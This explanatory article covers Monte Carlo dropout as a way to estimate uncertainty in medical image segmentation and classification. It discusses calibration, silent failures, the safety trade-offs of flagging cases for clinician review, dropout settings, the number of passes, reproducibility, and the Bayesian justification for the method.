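# Dropout-based uncertainty in medical image segmentation and classification, and what clinical use requires of it

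## Why would a clinician need to know when an image model is unsure?

Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) estimates how uncertain a neural network is about a particular prediction. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. MC dropout keeps it running after training, puts the same image through the network many times, and uses the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) named the method and gave it a theoretical basis in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. In medical imaging, researchers propose it as a safeguard in which software reads the scans and a clinician checks the cases where the answers vary too much.

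An accuracy of 92% describes a model's performance across many patients, but a clinician also wants to know how reliable its prediction is for the patient being examined. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* (2026) describes radiologists who wanted software to sort thymic tumours, which are rare growths in a gland behind the breastbone, by risk. Their colleagues built a model from more than ten years of the hospital's CT scans. The radiologists' main question was how sure they could be about its prediction for a new patient, given that the hospital had no more cases to train on.

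### Two tasks: a diagnosis and an outline

Classification gives a label to a whole image. For example, diabetes can damage the retina, so a model may be used to label a photograph of the back of a diabetic patient's eye "diseased" or "healthy". If the label is wrong, a patient whose sight is at risk goes home without a referral, or one with a healthy retina sees a specialist unnecessarily.

*Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (Xu, Udupa and colleagues, 2025) defines segmentation as giving a label to every point in an image. In a three-dimensional scan those points are voxels, the 3D counterpart of pixels. Each voxel is a small block of tissue, about a millimetre wide in the brain scans used in *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues, 2026). In radiotherapy, for example, the model marks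 each voxel as tumour or not tumour, and the treatment team aims the beam at the resulting outline. Any part of the tumour left outside the outline may get too little radiation, and any healthy tissue included in it gets a dose it did not need.

An outline is rarely simply right or wrong, so researchers grade it by its overlap with a reference that an expert drew or checked. The usual grade is the Dice score:

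Dice = 2 × (voxels in both outlines) ÷ (voxels in the predicted outline + voxels in the reference outline)

The Dice score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. If the model marks 800 voxels, the expert marks 1,000, and they share 720, the score is (2 × 720) ÷ (800 + 1,000) = 0.80.

The Dice score drops much more for a given boundary error in a small structure than in a large one. If the predicted outline of a cube-shaped tumour 50 voxels wide falls one voxel short on every side, the score is 0.94. The same error on a cube-shaped lesion 5 voxels wide gives a score of 0.36. The score can also stay high despite a serious miss. If a model outlines a tumour of 10,000 voxels perfectly but overlooks a second deposit of 200 voxels nearby, the score is 0.99.

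There is also no agreed score below which an outline has failed. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, point out that the threshold depends on the application. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues counted an outline of the hippocampus, a brain structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, as a failure below 0.82. Hémon, Boussot and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACT-Seg*, used a threshold of 0.7 for a network that outlines 126 structures from head to pelvis.

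### The softmax score, and failures that nobody notices

Most of these networks already produce a number that looks like a confidence. The network ends with one raw score per class, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax score of class k = exp(z_k) ÷ (sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j)

where z_k is the raw score for class k. Raw scores of 4 for "diseased" and 0 for "healthy" give a softmax score of 0.98 for "diseased". Raw scores of 10 and 0 give 0.99995. A segmentation network does the same sum at every voxel.

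The formula that produces the 0.98 uses only the model's raw scores. It doesn't measure whether the image resembles anything in the training set, so 0.98 doesn't necessarily mean a 98% chance of being right. If the retina model is given a chest X-ray, its outputs for "diseased" and "healthy" will still add up to 1, because it has no other classes.

Training also pushes a network's confidence up. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the score that the network gives to the correct class, so raising that score from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss on an image from about 0.105 to 0.010. Training therefore keeps raising scores even after the network classifies nearly every training image correctly. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) gave this explanation in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, after comparing an old 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on a standard set of everyday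 photographs. The old network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. The deeper one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Late in the training of another 110-layer network, they saw its error rate on new images fall from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse.

Networks can also give high confidence on images unlike those they were trained on. Many use a simple building block, the ReLU, which makes the raw scores change in straight lines as the input changes. Far from the training data those lines continue, the gap between the raw scores widens, and softmax turns a wide gap into a score near 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that such networks almost always give high confidence there. Gal and Ghahramani used the same problem to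 motivate MC dropout, illustrating it with a point far from the training data that a single ordinary run assigns to one class with probability 1.

In a clinic, an image "far from the training data" may simply be a blurry photograph. A 2026 review, *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, lists poor images, uncommon lesion types and new devices as cases where software can give an answer that looks reliable but is not. More accurate models can have the same problem. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026) audits six vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, on brain MRI. Confidence here was a figure each model gave with its answer, not the softmax score. Wrong answers often came with high stated confidence, and the most accurate of the six, Gemma-4-12B, was also the most confident when it was wrong.

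A wrong prediction made with high confidence is called a silent failure. Low confidence would at least give someone a reason to check the prediction. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) traced some examples in close-up photographs of skin lesions. They trained a classifier without any images from one cancer centre, then tested it on that centre's images. Some malignant lesions from that centre were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training images, which made them look like the benign ones. The classifier got such lesions wrong with high confidence.

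Calibrating a model would not eliminate silent failures. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80 of 100 predictions scored 0.8 are right. If a perfectly calibrated model scores 1,000 scans at 0.97 each, about 30 of its answers will be wrong, and the scores can't help a clinician find them because they are all the same. Bungert and colleagues argue more generally that preventing silent failures and calibrating a model are separate tasks.

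### What people want an uncertainty estimate for

Begoli, Bhattacharya and Kusnezov (2019), in *The need for uncertainty quantification in machine-assisted medical decision making*, argued that medical AI needed a formal discipline of uncertainty like the one in nuclear stockpile stewardship, where simulations have replaced physical tests. Begoli told Oak Ridge National Laboratory in an interview that medicine was "very far behind". Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, wrote that a medical model should be able to answer "I don't know", and noted that four of the most widely cited ones since 2016 could not abstain. To illustrate, they trained 1,000 simple models, each on a different random resampling of the same heart disease data. The average predicted risk was 55% for one patient and 65% for another, but the predictions for the second patient were twice as spread out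 (a standard deviation of 15.3 points against 7.6), so Kompa and colleagues would have investigated that patient further before deciding anything. Chua, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling prediction uncertainty in machine learning for healthcare*, argued that users in radiology need to know both a model's general accuracy and its degree of confidence in each prediction.

The most ambitious use is to accept the model's answer without a human check whenever its uncertainty is low. Gal and Ghahramani gave the example of a post office where a machine sorts letters by zip code and passes the uncertain ones to a person. The medical version would be a retinal camera in a town with no eye specialist. In an interview, Begoli hoped that automated scanners could reach people who have no access to a radiologist or an oncologist. This use depends on the confident answers being right, because nobody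 checks them.

A more modest use is to flag whole cases. A flag marks a case, or a region of an image, for a clinician to check because the model is unsure. In the set-up that Zenk and colleagues describe, each scan gets a single confidence number, and software or staff reject the outline if the number falls below a threshold. They focus on the whole scan because the next step often requires accepting or rejecting the entire outline, as when a program uses it to calculate an organ's volume.

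Flagging takes clinicians' time, and Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues give an idea of how much. They ran three hippocampus-outlining tools on the same scans and used the disagreement between the tools, rather than dropout, as the measure of uncertainty. At their chosen threshold, 100 scans would produce about 35 flags, of which around 15 would be real failures and 20 would be false alarms. The threshold caught about 92% of the failures, but someone would have to open all 35 flagged scans.

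The remaining use is to mark uncertain regions on a voxel-by-voxel map over the scan, so that a clinician who is already editing an outline can see where to start. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues suggest this could make corrections quicker. The uncertainty estimate can be less reliable here than in the other uses, because a person is looking at the scan anyway. But if the network misses a tumour with full confidence, that part of the map is blank, and the map will draw attention away from the tumour.

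### When flags make patients safer

The safety case for flags is that fewer errors will reach patients. For that to be so, four things have to hold at once:

1. Errors concentrate among the uncertain cases.
2. The threshold that separates uncertain from certain cases works at the hospital that uses the system.
3. Clinicians who review flagged cases actually correct them.
4. Clinicians do not check the unflagged cases so much less that the gain disappears.

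Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gets 80 of 1,000 scans wrong. If clinicians check every scan without uncertainty flags and catch half of the errors, 40 remain. Now suppose flags mark the 200 most uncertain scans, which contain 60 of the 80 errors. If reviewers, knowing these cases are doubtful, fix 90% of those errors, 6 remain. If nobody checks the other 800 scans, the 20 errors there also remain, for a total of 26. In this example, flagging leaves 14 fewer errors, and clinicians read only a fifth of the scans.

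Suppose instead that the 200 flagged scans contain only 30 of the errors. Reviewers fix 27 and leave 3. The other 50 errors are in the 800 unflagged scans, and with no check they all go through. In total, 53 errors remain, which is worse than having no flags.

| Errors among the 200 flagged scans | Check on the 800 unflagged scans | Errors left, flagged | Errors left, unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
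| No flags in use | Usual check on all 1,000 | – | – | 40 |
| 60 of 80 | None | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| 30 of 80 | None | 3 | 50 | 53 |
| 60 of 80 | Usual | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| 30 of 80 | Usual | 3 | 25 | 28 |

With no check on the unflagged scans, the hospital comes out ahead only if the flagged scans include at least 45 of the 80 errors. Flagging scans at random would include about 16 and leave about 66 errors in place. So the model's uncertainty has to be strongly related to its errors.

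Hémon and colleagues trained five copies of their network on different splits of the data and measured how often the copies disagreed. The 20% of structures with the most disagreement contained 75% of the failures for one version of the network and 81% for the other, which is about as good as the favourable case above. These results come from separately trained networks rather than dropout passes, and they count individual organs or bones rather than patients. The choice of signal made a large difference. They also tried the softmax scores of a single network, counting a structure as uncertain when the probabilities were spread over many classes. On MRI, for the more accurate of the two versions, this method rated a failed structure as more uncertain than a sound one only 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Ranking structures by size alone, with the smallest treated as the riskiest,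 gave 85%.

A threshold that works well in one place may not work in another. The row with 30 errors and the row with 60 could describe the same product before and after the hospital buys a different scanner. Scanner changes do affect accuracy. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres, in which moving a model to scans from another manufacturer or protocol lowered its AUC by an average of 0.05. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The flags may still work when accuracy falls, since uncertainty could rise along with the errors, but nobody should assume that it will. The hippocampus figures came from thresholds that Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues tuned separately for each dataset, using 30% of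 its expert-outlined cases, and a hospital without such cases of its own could not repeat that step. Hémon and colleagues say that their thresholds have not been validated for deployment.

The benefit of flagging also depends on how well reviewers handle the flagged scans. In the favourable case, with 60 errors among the flags and no check elsewhere, fixing only 40 of the 60 brings the total back to 40 errors, so the flags have not improved safety. The model was also right on 140 of the 200 flagged scans, and a reviewer who knows that a scan is doubtful may change a correct answer. If that happens in just 14 of the 140, the total rises from 26 to 40 and the whole gain is lost. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in cancer segmentation between catching failures and keeping outlines good. More sensitive detection also picked up borderline outlines that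 were clinically acceptable, and needless corrections made them worse. A 20-point gain in F1, a score that combines the share of failures caught with the share of flags that are real failures, came with a loss of 8 to 10 points of Dice.

The comparison between 26 and 53 used the extreme case in which clinicians ignore unflagged scans entirely. If they still check those scans as usual, even the poor flags help, and the total falls to 28. The flags stop helping once clinicians catch fewer than 13 of the 50 unflagged errors, or about a quarter, where they used to catch half. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own correct judgement, tends to lower the number they catch. The commercial appeal of flags adds to this pressure, because the time they save comes from looking less at unflagged scans.

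Clinicians can find some errors only through their ordinary review of the images. In the external test by Hémon and colleagues, the two versions of the network missed 75 and 88 structures completely. The method averages the disagreement inside the predicted outline, so these structures, which had no outline, had no score to compare with a threshold and were not flagged.

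## How does dropout produce an uncertainty estimate?

MC dropout produces the kind of disagreement from a single network that Hémon and colleagues used five networks to produce. It repurposes dropout, which developers normally use only in training.

### Dropout during training

A neural network consists of layers of units, and each unit computes a number from the outputs of the layer before it. In training with dropout, the software sets a random selection of these numbers to zero each time it processes an image. The pattern of which units are on and which are off is called the mask. At a dropout rate of 0.2, each unit has a 20% chance of being off, so about 800 units in a layer of 1,000 stay on, and the software makes a new random selection for the next image.

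Dropout protects against overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images and does badly on new ones. A network can't come to depend on any single unit if that unit is missing a fifth of the time. The missing units would also shrink the layer's total output, so most software multiplies the remaining units' outputs by 1 ÷ (1 − rate), or 1.25 at a rate of 0.2.

Dropout is normally switched off after training, so all the units run and the same image always gives the same answer. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes implementations that rescale the weights at this stage instead of rescaling the retained units during training, with the same effect.

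Papers differ in whether the dropout rate is the probability of dropping a unit or of keeping one. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability of dropping a unit, as this explanation does. In Gal and Ghahramani's formulas, p is the probability of keeping a unit, so 0.2 in one paper can mean the same as 0.8 in another.

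### Leaving the masks on

MC dropout changes what happens after training:

1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way.
2. For a new scan, leave dropout on and draw a random mask.
3. Run the network and record its softmax scores, for the whole image in classification or for every voxel in segmentation.
4. Draw a new mask and run the same scan again, until there are T passes.
5. Average the scores over the passes. The average is the prediction.
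6. Measure how much the scores vary from pass to pass. The variation is the uncertainty.

"Monte Carlo" means estimating a quantity by repeated random sampling. Gal and Ghahramani stressed that the method leaves the model unchanged, so it also works on existing networks trained with dropout. They also argued that the passes approximate a Bayesian calculation, but this is disputed.

In a made-up example, an ordinary run scores two voxels 0.98 for "tumour", from a raw score of 4 for tumour and 0 for healthy tissue. At the first voxel, ten units contribute 0.4 each to the 4. At the second, a single unit contributes all of it. Dropout at a rate of 0.2 removes each unit with a probability of 20% and multiplies the remaining ones by 1.25. At the first voxel, a pass that loses two of the ten units still gives a raw score of 4 (8 × 0.4 × 1.25), and even a pass that loses four gives 3, which softmax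 turns into 0.95. At the second voxel, 80% of passes give 0.99, but in the other 20% the raw score falls to 0 and the softmax score to 0.5. Over twenty passes, the second voxel's score therefore varies much more than the first's, although an ordinary run scores them the same.

Mechanically, the spread of the predictions measures how much the answer depends on particular parts of the network. In *Confidence is Not Reliability*, Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026) describe the spread for one of the two brain tumour networks they tested as the model's sensitivity to losing some of its feature channels.

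Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which behave differently in training and in use. Software often has a single "training mode" switch, and using it to turn on dropout also changes how the normalisation layers behave. Wong and colleagues avoided this problem by turning on only the dropout layers.

### From passes to numbers

Write p_t(c) for the softmax score of class c in pass t. The average and the variance of each class's score over T passes are:

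mean: p̄(c) = (1/T) × sum over passes of p_t(c)

variance: V(c) = (1/(T − 1)) × sum over passes of (p_t(c) − p̄(c))²

The other three common measures use entropy, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits.

predictive entropy: H = − sum over classes of p̄(c) × log₂ p̄(c)

expected entropy: E = (1/T) × sum over passes of [ − sum over classes of p_t(c) × log₂ p_t(c) ]

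mutual information: MI = H − E

Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average prediction across the dropout passes, while expected entropy is the average of the entropies of the individual passes. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, and is never negative. It measures the part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between passes.

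Three voxels, each with 20 passes and two classes, show how the measures come apart.

| Score for "tumour" in the 20 passes | Mean | Variance | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ten at 0.95, ten at 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| All 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

A voxel that gets 0.5 on every pass and a voxel whose passes are split evenly between 0.95 and 0.05 have the same mean and the same predictive entropy. Mutual information is high for the second voxel because each pass gives a fairly confident prediction but the predictions conflict. It is zero for the first because all the passes agree. A common reading, which Wong and colleagues adopt, is that expected entropy reflects ambiguity in the image (aleatoric uncertainty) and mutual information reflects gaps in what the model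 has learned (epistemic uncertainty).

All of the measures assign almost no uncertainty to the voxel at 0.99. If it is actually healthy tissue, all 20 passes have made the same mistake, and no formula that uses only the passes can detect it. Running 500 passes instead of 20 would not expose this silent failure.

Variance and mutual information both measure disagreement between passes, but they can rank voxels differently, so which cases appear most uncertain depends partly on the formula. For example, passes that alternate between 0.45 and 0.55 have the same variance as passes that alternate between 0.01 and 0.11. But mutual information is about five times as high for the second set (0.037 bits, compared with 0.007), because entropy curves more sharply near 0 than near 0.5.

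Some software computes entropy with natural logarithms instead of base 2, which makes every value about 0.69 times as large, so a threshold of 0.3 bits becomes 0.21 nats. The maximum entropy also grows with the number of classes, from 1 bit for two classes to 1.58 bits for three, such as the three tumour grades that Mosquera Rojas and colleagues predict.

In classification, each image gets one value of each measure, while in segmentation every voxel gets its own, and together these values form an uncertainty map. Flagging a whole scan requires a single number. This can come from summarising the map, for instance by averaging it over the predicted tumour, or from a measure that doesn't use the map, such as pairwise Dice, which compares the outlines from different passes.

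### Dropout rate

Mosquera Rojas and colleagues trained a network on MRI scans from 1,466 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, to outline the tumour and predict its grade and two genetic markers. They then varied the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.6 in steps of 0.05, and higher rates generally raised all three entropy-based measures of uncertainty. An uncertainty of 0.3 therefore means little without the dropout rate, and a hospital whose supplier changes the rate needs a new threshold.

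Too much dropout also made the predictions worse. The average Dice score on the 236 test patients peaked at a rate of 0.25. For the grade and one of the markers, the stated probabilities matched the observed accuracy best at the same rate. They chose 0.25 for everything, although the best rate for the other marker was 0.2, the lowest they tried, so an even lower rate might have been better for it.

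Other papers use different dropout rates. *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimates for Predicting Segmentation Quality* (2018) reports a rate of 0.5, copied from an earlier network for everyday photographs. *QCResUNet* (2024) also reports 0.5, while Wong and colleagues used 0.2. Lower rates look safer on the evidence from glioma, but the best rate depends on which layers use dropout.

### Which layers, and what to drop

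Most medical segmentation networks follow a design called the U-Net. Its first half, the encoder, shrinks the image step by step into a compact summary, and its second half, the decoder, expands the summary back into a full-size outline. Dropout can go in either half or both.

The theory favours using dropout after every layer. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, tested this with a small network on two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday photographs. The network performed very badly with one ordinary run at test time, but better than all the alternatives when they averaged 50 passes. They suggested that people had avoided dropout after convolutions, the pattern-detecting layers that make up most of an image network, because earlier tests had used only ordinary runs.

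Medical imaging researchers are more cautious about where they place dropout. *Enhanced Uncertainty Estimation in Ultrasound Image Segmentation with MSU-Net* (2024) uses it only in the decoder, on the grounds that placing it after every convolution can make the network fit its data less well. *PULASki* (2023), by contrast, describes dropout after every encoder and decoder block.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation via Monte-Carlo Frequency Dropout*, Zeevi and colleagues (2025) tested dropout on prostate MRI, liver CT and chest X-rays. They added it to the encoder, the decoder or both, at six rates from 0.01 to 0.32. In the liver and most of the prostate tasks, ordinary dropout gave better-calibrated uncertainty in the encoder or in both halves than in the decoder alone. For liver tumours, high rates worked better in the encoder and low rates in the decoder. Lower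 rates were usually better, but not for the liver. They concluded that the best settings vary with the task and the type of scan, so a team has to search for its own settings using its own labelled cases. They had only 36 to 40 cases per task, which is not many for comparing 18 combinations of placement and rate.

Dropout methods also differ in what they switch off. A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids, called channels, each of which records where in the image a particular pattern appears. Ordinary dropout zeroes scattered points in these grids. Neighbouring points hold much the same information, so this may remove little, and Zeevi and colleagues show that it can also break up real edges and create false ones. Other methods drop whole channels, so that a pattern disappears from the entire scan. Wong and colleagues did this, as did *PULASki*, which calls it spatial dropout. Wong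 and colleagues used only whole-channel masks, so we can't tell from their results whether the choice mattered.

Zeevi and colleagues proposed a newer variant called frequency dropout. It uses a Fourier transform to rewrite a grid as a sum of waves, from broad gradual ones to fine ripples, then deletes a random selection of the waves and converts the rest back. Each deletion changes the whole grid a little but preserves its edges and shapes better than ordinary dropout does. With each method at its best settings, frequency dropout gave better-calibrated uncertainty, though the two were close on liver tumours. Their accuracy on liver tumours differed more. After 30 passes, ordinary dropout had lowered the Dice score by about 12% from its starting value of 0.606, while frequency dropout had raised it by about 4%. The extra transforms take time on large grids.

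### Number of passes

Wong and colleagues put the usual range in segmentation at 10 to 50 passes, and used 20. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues tried 10 to 100 and found that average uncertainty levelled off at 20 to 30, depending on the task. The ultrasound paper reports no significant gain beyond 30. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) reports results from 200 passes for networks that choose between two classes, with no significant difference at 50 or 500. The number can be higher outside diagnosis. In *Visual Analysis of Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks for Deep Image Synthesis* (2024), average uncertainty for image-generating networks settled only at about 100.

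Even if the average uncertainty over a test set levels off by 30 passes, the values for individual patients may still change when the passes are repeated. With few passes, mutual information comes out slightly too low, because the average prediction sits closer to the passes that produced it than it would to a fresh set. The shortfall is roughly 1/T of the true value, where T is the number of passes: 10% at 10 passes, 5% at 20 and 3% at 30. It affects every patient in the same direction, so it shows up in the average and shrinks as passes are added. The random error for each patient is much larger, but it largely cancels out over 236 people because it raises some values and lowers others. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the ranking of patients stays stable when the passes are repeated. They name this as future work, especially if uncertainty is to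 decide who gets referred.

### Adding dropout to a finished network

Many networks in use have no dropout to leave on. nnU-Net, which many groups use as their standard software for medical segmentation, automatically configures and trains a U-Net for each new dataset, with no active dropout by default. Zeevi and colleagues had to insert dropout layers into their trained nnU-Net models. A hospital with an nnU-Net model can therefore retrain it with dropout, or insert dropout afterwards and hope that the network still performs well.

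Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, studied the second option, which they call injection. All their tasks were regression, where the network predicts a quantity. On eight small tabular datasets, injected dropout was on average more accurate than dropout in training, because the tiny networks had no spare capacity. On five sets of surveillance images, where a convolutional network estimates the size of a crowd, injecting dropout at the usual rates made the errors grow exponentially, because a network trained without dropout does badly when units are removed. They had to use rates between 0.001 and 0.01 instead.

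At rates that low the passes barely differ, so the variance is far too small to match the errors. Their remedy is to multiply every variance by one constant, calculated on held-out cases:

C = average over cases of (squared error ÷ variance)

If the squared errors are typically nine times the variance, C is 9. Using this constant greatly improved the fit, but the uncertainty was still poorly calibrated in the crowd-counting tests, with a calibration error above 0.3 in most cases (0.5 is the worst possible). A second adjustment of the constant reduced this error.

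The constant matters less for flagging scans, because multiplying all the variances by the same number doesn't change the order of the cases. It matters when someone uses the variance itself, for example as a margin of error.

Brain tumour segmentation seems to tolerate injected dropout better. Wong and colleagues injected whole-channel dropout into a ready-made network at a rate of 0.2, 20 times the highest rate Ledda and colleagues used for crowds. In 126 patients, the average Dice score fell by less than 0.01 for each of the three tumour regions. But the 12% loss on liver tumours also came from injected dropout, so anyone who injects it needs to measure accuracy again on their own network.

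### Computing time

Twenty passes take twenty times the computation of one. Gal and Ghahramani treated this as a minor problem because a graphics card can process many copies of the same image at once, each with its own mask, in about the time of one pass. That works for small inputs. For example, *TrustNet* (Inamdar, Gudigar and colleagues, 2026) uses MC dropout to pick out doubtful stroke cases for expert review, with a network of only 0.66 million parameters that reads single CT slices.

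Running the network repeatedly with dropout works much less well for 3D segmentation. A full scan is usually too big for GPU memory, so the software cuts it into overlapping blocks and runs the network on each. A CT scan of 512 × 512 × 400 voxels, cut into blocks 128 voxels wide that overlap by half, gives 7 × 7 × 6 = 294 blocks. Twenty passes therefore require 5,880 runs of the network. If each run takes a tenth of a second, processing time rises from about half a minute to almost ten minutes. This may be fine for a radiotherapy plan that someone will check the next day, but not for a suspected stroke.

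Layers before the first dropout layer give the same output in every pass, so the software needs to run them only once. If only the decoder has dropout, the whole encoder runs once. The software also doesn't need to store every pass. For one patient, Wong and colleagues' 20 passes over a block of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels and three tumour regions produce about 126 million probabilities. But a program can add each pass's scores, their squares and their entropies to running totals, discard the pass, and still compute every measure above. Pim and Pryer (2026), in *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, combine many short runs with a few long ones and reuse masks between them. Their scheme was more accurate than plain MC dropout for the same computation, but they tested it on networks that solve differential equations, not on scans.

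### A different answer on the next run

Because the masks are random, the same scan gives a slightly different uncertainty each time. Pim and Pryer give exact formulas for the size of this error. Let μ₂ be the variance that one would get from an unlimited number of passes, and μ₄ the average fourth power of the passes' distance from their mean. Then:

variance of the estimated mean = μ₂ ÷ T

variance of the estimated variance = (1/T) × (μ₄ − ((T − 3)/(T − 1)) × μ₂²)

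In the first formula, the error in the mean shrinks with the square root of T, so halving it takes four times as many passes. If the passes follow a bell curve, μ₄ equals 3μ₂² and the second formula reduces to 2μ₂² ÷ (T − 1). The typical error in the variance, as a fraction of the variance, is then √(2 ÷ (T − 1)).

The second formula is the worrying one for flagging. If a hospital flags a diagnosis when the variance of its score is above 0.010, a patient whose true variance is 0.011 should be flagged. The last column of the table gives the chance that a run misses this patient, assuming the bell curve.

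| Passes | Typical error in the mean score, if passes have a standard deviation of 0.10 | Typical error in the variance | Chance that this patient is not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032 | 47% | 48% |
| 20 | 0.022 | 32% | 43% |
| 50 | 0.014 | 20% | 35% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 14% | 27% |
| 500 | 0.004 | 6% | 7% |

At 20 passes, the prediction is fairly steady, but two runs on this patient would disagree about the flag about half the time. Patients far from the threshold get consistent results. Someone with a variance of 0.05, for example, will be flagged on practically every run. The instability therefore affects borderline cases, and how many of those a hospital has depends on where its threshold falls.

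In segmentation, averaging the uncertainty over thousands of voxels removes some of the noise, but the reduction is limited because each dropout mask affects many voxels together. A pass that drops an important channel shifts them all.

Fixing the random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random choices, makes the dropout masks repeatable. Wong and colleagues computed a seed for each pass from a master number, the patient's position in the list and the pass number. Running the same patient again then uses the same 20 masks, so a colleague can reproduce the result and an auditor can find out why a scan was or wasn't flagged.

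But a fixed seed doesn't make the estimate any more accurate. The borderline patient still has a 43% chance of missing a flag, and rerunning with the same seed only repeats the first result. With seeds like those of Wong and colleagues, a patient who moves to another place in the list also gets new masks. Using the same masks for everyone instead compares all patients on the same 20 thinned-out networks, so chance has less effect on their ranking. Even then, the result may not repeat exactly. Graphics cards can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the last decimal places, and a software update can change the sequence of random numbers altogether.

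Running more passes is the only real fix, but not every scan needs them. A hospital could run 20 passes on each scan and several hundred on the few whose results fall near the threshold.

### Deep ensembles and test-time augmentation

A deep ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues trained five networks with the same design and data but different random seeds, which changed the starting weights, the order of the training images and the random alterations made to them. With dropout off, they ran each network once and applied the same entropy formulas to the five sets of scores. Training an ensemble of five takes five times as much computation, but each scan then needs only five runs, against 20 or 30 for MC dropout. *Visual Analysis of Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks for Deep Image Synthesis* found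 ensembles faster to run for this reason. Because the networks are fixed, an ensemble also gives the same scan the same uncertainty every time, apart from rounding. Users of nnU-Net often have an ensemble already, since its standard five-fold training produces five networks. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues also combined the methods by running each of the five networks with dropout on, which takes 150 runs per scan at 30 runs per network.

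Test-time augmentation varies the image rather than the network. The software runs the network on flipped, rotated or otherwise altered copies of the scan, then turns the resulting outlines back to the original position. NVIDIA's *nnUNet for PyTorch* does this with every combination of flips, which makes eight versions of a 3D scan counting the original, and averages the results to get a more accurate outline, though this takes longer. Measuring how much the eight results differ gives an uncertainty estimate without running the network again. The method needs no dropout or extra training, so it works on almost any trained network. It measures only how much the result changes when the image is presented differently, and a network trained on many flipped images may give the same wrong answer for all eight versions.

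## Does dropout uncertainty measure what the model does not know?

Many medical imaging papers treat the spread of predictions across dropout passes as a measure of what the model has not learned. This interpretation comes from Gal and Ghahramani, who argued that training with dropout is a form of approximate Bayesian inference.

### The Bayesian argument

Ordinary training produces a single set of weights, the numbers that determine what a network computes. With a few hundred training scans, many other sets would fit about as well but might give different predictions for the next patient. Bayesian inference uses all possible sets. It starts with a prior, which gives each set a probability before any data arrive, and then raises the probability of the sets that predict the training labels well. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. The prediction for a new scan is the average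 of all the networks' predictions, weighted by posterior probability. The probable networks agree where the training data determine the answer, and their predictions vary more elsewhere.

Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a network with millions of weights. Variational inference approximates it with a simpler distribution that is easy to sample from, and makes that distribution as close as possible to the posterior. Closeness is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they become more different.

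Gal and Ghahramani built their simpler distribution out of dropout masks. Start with one set of weights and switch off random units, and each mask leaves a different thinned network. They argued that bringing this collection as close as possible to the posterior leads to the same loss as ordinary dropout training with weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights:

loss = average error under random masks + λ × sum of squared weights

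where λ sets the strength of the penalty. On this account, anyone who has trained a network this way has already fitted an approximate posterior, and each pass draws one plausible network from it.

Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the idea with about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii, using networks to extend the curve past the end of the data. Far beyond the last measurement, an ordinary run gave a senseless value with high confidence. The average of the dropout passes was also wrong, but the passes were widely spread, as they should be. That network used ReLU units. When they replaced these with TanH units, whose output levels off, the spread stopped growing with distance from the data. They attributed this to each type of unit corresponding to a different prior. In practice, developers choose a type of unit for accuracy or speed, and few consider what it implies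 about uncertainty.

The argument assumes dropout before every layer of weights. When only some layers have dropout, Gal and Ghahramani treat only those layers as Bayesian. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) applies dropout at one point, between the decoder and the final layer that labels the pixels, and then describes mutual information as isolating epistemic uncertainty. But everything before that point is identical in all 30 passes, so disagreement between passes can only reflect uncertainty about how the final layer combines the features, not about whether the encoder and decoder found the right ones. Adding dropout to an already trained network has even less support, because that network was not trained on the loss above.

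### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

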